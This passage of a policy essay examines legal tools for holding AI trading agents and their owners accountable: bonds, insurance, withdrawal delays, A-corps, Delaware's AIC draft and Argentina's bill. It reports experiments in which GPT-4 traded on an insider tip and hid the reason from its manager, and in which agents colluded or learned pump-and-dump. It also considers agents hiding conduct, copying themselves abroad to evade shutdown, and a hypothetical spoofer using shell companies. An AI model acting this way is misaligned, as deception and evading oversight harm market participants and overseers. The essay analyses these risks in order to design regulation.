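The objection about concentration is harder to answer. Large brokers can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of accounts, while small ones may have to close. If only three or four firms remained, a customer they all refused would be shut out of the market, even if that customer had broken no rules. Regulators could allow small brokers to share monitoring services, or cap their liability according to size. These measures would help, but I doubt they would remove large brokers' advantage.

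Strict rules may also push agents towards venues without brokers, or principals towards models that they run on their own computers. Market manipulators have less scope to switch venues, because someone who wants to move the price of wheat futures in Chicago has to trade them there, and every order passes through a clearing member. A principal who only wants easy money could cheat people on a decentralised exchange instead, which would protect the CME's traders but harm that exchange's users. Liability for agent providers is easier to escape, since anyone can download an open model and run it where no provider can see what it does.

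### Insurance and surety

When an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that the customer depended entirely on his goodwill. The paper predicts that providers will offer insurance as a guarantee that their agents are trustworthy. It also warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records, so an insurer would need evidence that the agent can't edit.

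Insurance would help the traders who lost money to Ana's agent, but it could weaken deterrence, because the insurer would pay for her carelessness. An insurer can counter this by charging less for agents with spending limits and alerts. Insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might cover Ana's first morning of spoofing but not what she did after the ban.

Insurers need to know how often agents cause harm before they can set sensible prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk as largely unpriced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents. The report calls for insurers to pool incident data, as they did with medical malpractice claims, where pooling led to safer practices and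 far fewer deaths. It also warns that insurers might all withdraw after a catastrophe, as they did from terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks. A market that required every agent to have insurance could then come to a halt.

A surety may suit this problem better than an insurer. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares agents with building contractors, whose clients often require a performance bond from a surety company. If the contractor fails, the surety pays the client and then tries to recover the money from the contractor. A surety would therefore want to know who Ana was and what she owned before backing her company. Small traders would also not have to lock up the full amount of the bond. At a 3% premium, a $5,000 bond would cost $150 a year.

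### Limiting what an agent can do with money

An exchange or broker can also delay withdrawals. If profits have to stay in a new account for a month, the exchange can take them back without finding anyone, and the bond can be much smaller. Suppose again that Ana's agent makes $20,000 a day, a new company costs her $2,000, and the exchange catches 90% of such accounts but never traces them to her:

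| Trading days before expulsion | Bond needed if she can withdraw profits at once | Bond needed if profits stay in the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,200 | $200 |
| 5 | $109,100 | $9,100 |
| 10 | $220,200 | $20,200 |

Honest traders would wait a month for their first profits, which is much easier than finding $200,000. Ana might try to get the money out by deliberately losing it to another account she controls, but exchanges already look for trades like that.

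Participants at the August 2026 workshop discussed broader limits on agents' access to payment systems. They were mainly concerned that agents might accumulate wealth faster than regulators could respond, whether on a criminal's instructions or on their own initiative. Hadfield and colleagues mention compliance checks before an agent can make payments, restrictions on the kinds of transaction it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Freezing accounts is the most useful of these against Ana because it works before anyone has identified her.

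They doubt that extending KYC across the whole economy would work, because it would be onerous and hard to apply effectively or evenly. That seems right. Ana's second company passed its broker's checks, and making every online shop repeat them would burden many people without revealing that she was behind the company.

They also worry that strict limits would drive agents to cryptocurrency, which lets them avoid identity checks and make payments that nobody can reverse. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs them to. This could stop an agent from deciding by itself to open a wallet, but Ana could still give the instruction.

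## Making the agent itself answerable

Fines and bonds take the principal's money and rely on the principal to rein in the software. Arbel and colleagues think the law should also be able to penalise the agent directly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Principals can't fully control what their agents do.
2. Competent agents pursue goals, and they need money and computing power to reach them.
3. An agent that would lose those resources by breaking a rule therefore has a reason to obey it.

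When Arbel and colleagues say an agent "wants" something, they mean only that describing it this way helps predict what it will do. The argument doesn't require the agent to feel fear or regret. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it usually avoids moves that lose it.

Principals lack full control of their agents. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which trading agents learned to pump and dump (push up a share's price and then sell) without anyone asking them to. They add that a principal who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. But Ana could have prevented most of the spoofing by capping unfilled orders, without checking every decision. The case for penalising agents is stronger where no simple limit would help, for instance when an agent negotiates contracts and might mislead the other side.

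The claim about resources is weaker, because the money an agent uses today almost always belongs to someone else. A fine on Ana's company reduces the profit she told the agent to make, so an agent that knew about the fine would already have a reason to avoid it. Penalizing the agent separately adds something only if its goal has diverged from hers. An agent whose task ends on Friday also has no reason to avoid a fine that arrives two years later.

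Even an agent that responds to penalties may do so by hiding what it does. If hiding serves its goals better than obeying, a competent agent will hide, as Ana did when she used her cousin's name.

### Do penalties change what language models do?

The most relevant experiment uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms earn more if they all produce less. In a 2024 version with several products, language-model agents divided the market, each concentrating on some products and leaving the rest to its rivals.

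*Institutional AI* (2026) repeated this set-up under three regimes. In the first, the agents faced no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion. In the third, a separate system monitored the market, applied penalties from a published set of rules and kept a log that nobody could alter. With 90 runs per regime across six combinations of models, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with enforcement, while the written ban alone made no reliable difference.

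This is good evidence that enforcement can work where instructions fail. But the monitoring system had much better information about the market than most real regulators have, and the agents couldn't return under new names. The agents also learned about penalties by reading text, so some of the effect may have come from repeated, specific warnings rather than from losing money. Sending the same warnings without the penalties would test this.

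In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal tip about a merger. It usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. When the researchers made the trade less profitable and told the model that it was more likely to be caught, it broke the rule less often but didn't stop altogether. Forbidding insider trading in the instructions also made it less common. GPT-4 is old by current standards, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that it both responded to risk and lied about why it traded.

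More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better under threat of a fine. In a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could contribute to a common fund and join a group whose members could pay to punish each other. Some conventional models reached high levels of cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often kept their money. That may have been sensible if the other agents seldom paid to punish them.

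None of these experiments let a punished agent return as a newcomer, the case an exchange would most want to know about. An inexpensive experiment could test this case by letting the agents in the Cournot market buy new identities and raising the price until they stop colluding.

### A company for the agent to run

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to give agents something to lose. Humans own it and AI systems run it. Like any company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry lists its human owners, and a sale takes effect only once the registry has recorded it.

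Suppose Ana registers an A-corp, puts money into it and gives an agent the company's private key. Whoever holds that key can do anything the company can do. The agent can issue delegation tokens to sub-agents. Banks and brokers check each signature against the registry. If an act carries no valid certificate, the law doesn't treat it as the company's act.

If the certificate is valid, the A-corp can't defend itself by blaming a rogue sub-agent, because the law recognises no one inside the company who could be held responsible instead. If the A-corp spoofs a market, a court can take its money. The agents running it then have less to spend on the computing power they need to run.

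Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity, or telling one agent from another. They imagine two copies of Claude, one that has to book a flight to Istanbul and one that has to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key and gives the other copy full control, the other may spend the money on the Copenhagen ticket. The Istanbul copy will therefore share only narrow powers until it knows more about the other's goals. Companies that share control carelessly will run out of money, so the survivors should be those whose agents have compatible goals, without a regulator having to work out what those goals are.

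Competition may well produce companies with consistent goals, but it won't make those goals lawful. If spoofing earns $1,000 each time and the expected penalty is $401, as in an earlier example, the A-corps that spoof will grow faster than the honest ones. Competition also works slowly, so a badly run A-corp can harm many people before it goes bankrupt.

Another problem is that if Ana, the owner, takes out the profits every evening, the agents have little left to protect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to pay agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals, but Ana seems very unlikely to agree to that.

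The A-corp proposal would not rely on voluntary registration alone, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Eventually the law would require agents to use A-corps for public-facing activity and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

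Two of the objections that Arbel and colleagues answer concern much more powerful agents. The first is that an agent might behave well until it was rich enough to do serious damage. They reply that money in an A-corp is at least visible and easy to confiscate, and that other A-corps would want to stop a rogue that threatened their trade. Confiscation works only if a court can act before the agent moves the money. The second objection is that A-corps might come to own most of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors. This assumes governments would still have power over such companies, which the objection gives reason to doubt.

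### Cheap shells

Arbel and colleagues would normally give A-corp owners limited liability, so Ana could lose what she put into the company but not her house. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that it would often be unfair to make owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and hold an owner personally liable if the company had too little capital or was used to hide fraud.

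Someone who can replace a company as easily as an agent can exploit this. Suppose an A-corp costs $2,000 to set up and must hold $10,000. Ana's agent spoofs for five days, and she withdraws the $100,000 it makes. If the exchange catches 90% of such companies but limited liability stops it from recovering money from Ana herself, she loses $10,800 on average. The required capital works like a bond, but $10,000 is far too little to deter her.

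Arbel and colleagues promise to discuss criminals who evade penalties by switching identities, but they don't do so in their chapter on objections. They point out in a footnote that registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating too many A-corps, and that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable name and an honest business to run, which the people a venue needs to worry about lack.

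Piercing the veil would help against Ana only if a court could establish that she was behind the company, and she might register it in her cousin's name. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly to criminals. Hadfield and colleagues see some benefits in letting people sue an agent for breach of contract, but they doubt that accountability requires it, since tort law and ordinary companies already exist. They also worry that firms would shift their own liability onto agents.

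### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, is considering something similar. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft General Assembly bill dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC and keep a signed record of everything it did. The bill would allow these companies only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules. Each test could last up to two years, and the law would expire after three years.

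An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware company or similar entity, and it must prove that it has enough capital and disclose any past penalties against itself or its key staff. A committee of officials and outside experts would have to approve each applicant. This would make replacing a banned AIC much slower than replacing an ordinary company.

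The public filing names the member but not the humans who own it. The member appoints a human representative whom litigants can contact, but that person needn't own anything. Ana could therefore put her cousin in charge of the member company and try to hide behind it, much as she did with her broker. The draft is weaker than the A-corp proposal in this respect.

The draft would partly close the intent gap that protected Ana on the first morning. It presumes that an agent intended everything it did and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. An AIC whose agent repeatedly placed and cancelled large orders would have to explain why that wasn't deliberate. The presumption wouldn't settle a federal spoofing case, because a state can't rewrite the Commodity Exchange Act, but it shows how a legislature could deal with the problem.

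The member isn't normally liable for the AIC's debts as long as the company is "adequately capitalized", which means it has enough money for its business, including a minimum amount in cash that Delaware's Secretary of State would set. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or for conduct it knew or should have known was illegal, or if it knowingly or carelessly lets the AIC act outside its stated purpose.

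But another clause requires the member to top up the company whenever its capital falls short, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, the AIC has $60,000, and a court orders it to pay $450,000. To be adequately capitalised again, the AIC would need assets of more than $500,000, so the member would have to add more than $440,000. Read literally, the top-up clause would make the member pay the whole judgment, but under a different clause the member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

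Jenkins (2026) criticizes the bill, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. He also notes that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the bill's liability shield would work. If creditors can enforce the top-up duty in full, Jenkins's objection is weaker, but few companies will want to use the new form.

An AIC would also struggle to trade futures. Before dealing with another business, it would have to provide its member's name, its registration number and several warnings. Because trading on the CME is anonymous, the AIC wouldn't know whom to tell. The sandbox seems better suited to agents that sell services to companies.

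*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal identity gives injured parties "a defined target" for damages. Neither author is neutral. Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal work, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee. They are right that a named company is easier to sue than software. But Ana already has a named company, so the AIC would add little in her case beyond the capital requirement and the presumption of intent.

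The bill isn't law and may change. Delaware News describes a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. The June draft has no sponsor or bill number, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported at the end of that month that legislators would probably introduce it in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

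### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further, and on 29 May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. Diario Judicial (2026) reported on 1 June that the bill had reached the Senate. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentine law currently has no concept of a company without people behind it.

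The government's text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), opens with the conventional definition that a company exists when one or more persons organise themselves and commit to contribute to a business. Its special categories are new. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), AI agents or robots could run a company that signs contracts and owns assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

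However, even the most autonomous type of company, which would record its structure on a blockchain, would need several humans. It would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The promoter, who sets the company up, would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Legal analysts quoted by The Next Web add that directors who configure or supervise an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

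Holding the promoter liable is a good idea, because somebody always has to start the company. But if that liability covers only obligations that exist at formation, it won't help a trader the company cheats three years later. That trader would have to show that a human had configured or supervised the system badly, or settle for whatever money the company had left.

Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, since officials would have a named entity to pursue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing the accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law is supposed to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, thinks an agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei is right that a named entity would help officials, but it is of little use to a creditor if it has no money.

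A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies but seems to put more weight on the humans. The summary of the bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, lists the identification of the companies' real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties. Congress was still considering the government's proposal in late August, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

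### Agents that nobody owns

A-corps and AICs have owners, but Leibo and colleagues are more interested in agents that don't, such as a self-funding one that outlives its owner. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. On this view, a court could make an agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on maritime law. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it and pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. It might also order hosting companies to cut off the agent's computing power or network access.

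To be answerable itself, an agent needs an "address", a stable way for others to identify it, contact it and hold it to its obligations. Companies get one by registering. An agent's address might be a registry entry or a cryptographic identifier that keeps working when no human owner can be found.

The comparison with ships fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship is worth a lot, can be in only one port at a time and takes years to replace. If a court seizes one copy of an agent, another can start elsewhere within seconds, and the seized copy may have no resale value because anyone can download the same model. But the agent can't spend the same dollar from two wallets, so a court should seize its wallet first.

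Truly ownerless agents may also be rarer than they seem. When a person dies, their property normally passes to their heirs, and that would probably include the agent's wallet. The heirs might not know the wallet exists or have the key, but a court would have someone to notify, and the heirs would have a good reason to help if there was money left after the claims had been paid.

### Ooki DAO, which didn't turn up in court

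American courts have already dealt with software whose creators tried to leave it without an owner. bZeroX ran a blockchain program that let people trade with borrowed money, but it did not register with the CFTC or check customers' identities. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to what became Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation, which is a group that runs a blockchain project by voting with digital tokens. The founders had told members that the change would protect the project from regulators.

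In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and both founders for $250,000, and sued the DAO on the same day. Since the DAO had no office, the agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose who haven't formed a company. He also told the CFTC to deliver the papers to the two founders, because they held tokens.

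Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website, and banned it from trading.

The case shows that giving control to a crowd doesn't put a project beyond the reach of the courts. But it was a default judgment, so no opponent tested the CFTC's arguments, and it left open whether each person who voted owed any of the money. It would also be hard to apply to an agent acting alone, because an association needs members and an agent trading from its own wallet might have none.

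### Tornado Cash, which nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that mix many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main programs. Two years later the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

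Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury for putting it on the sanctions list, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person had an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. They also noted that the programs had kept running after they were listed. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

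The authorities had more success prosecuting people. A Dutch court convicted the developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges.

Companies around the program could also act. On the day of the listing, Circle, which issues a digital currency worth one dollar per unit, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses without needing anyone's private key. An agent's funds could be frozen the same way if it held them in such a currency, but no company can freeze ether, Ethereum's own currency.

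The court's reasoning might protect an ownerless agent's software, at least if anyone can download the model and nobody can stop others from using it. It probably wouldn't protect the agent's money, because whoever holds the key can keep everyone else out of the wallet, which is close to what ownership means.

Agents based on language models are also easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Thousands of computers around the world run Tornado Cash's programs on Ethereum, and no single operator can switch them off. A language model needs powerful servers, which the agent has to pay a company to use. A court with jurisdiction over that company could order it to shut the agent down. The agent might have copies ready to run on servers in another country, but they couldn't pay for those servers if the court had already frozen the agent's money.
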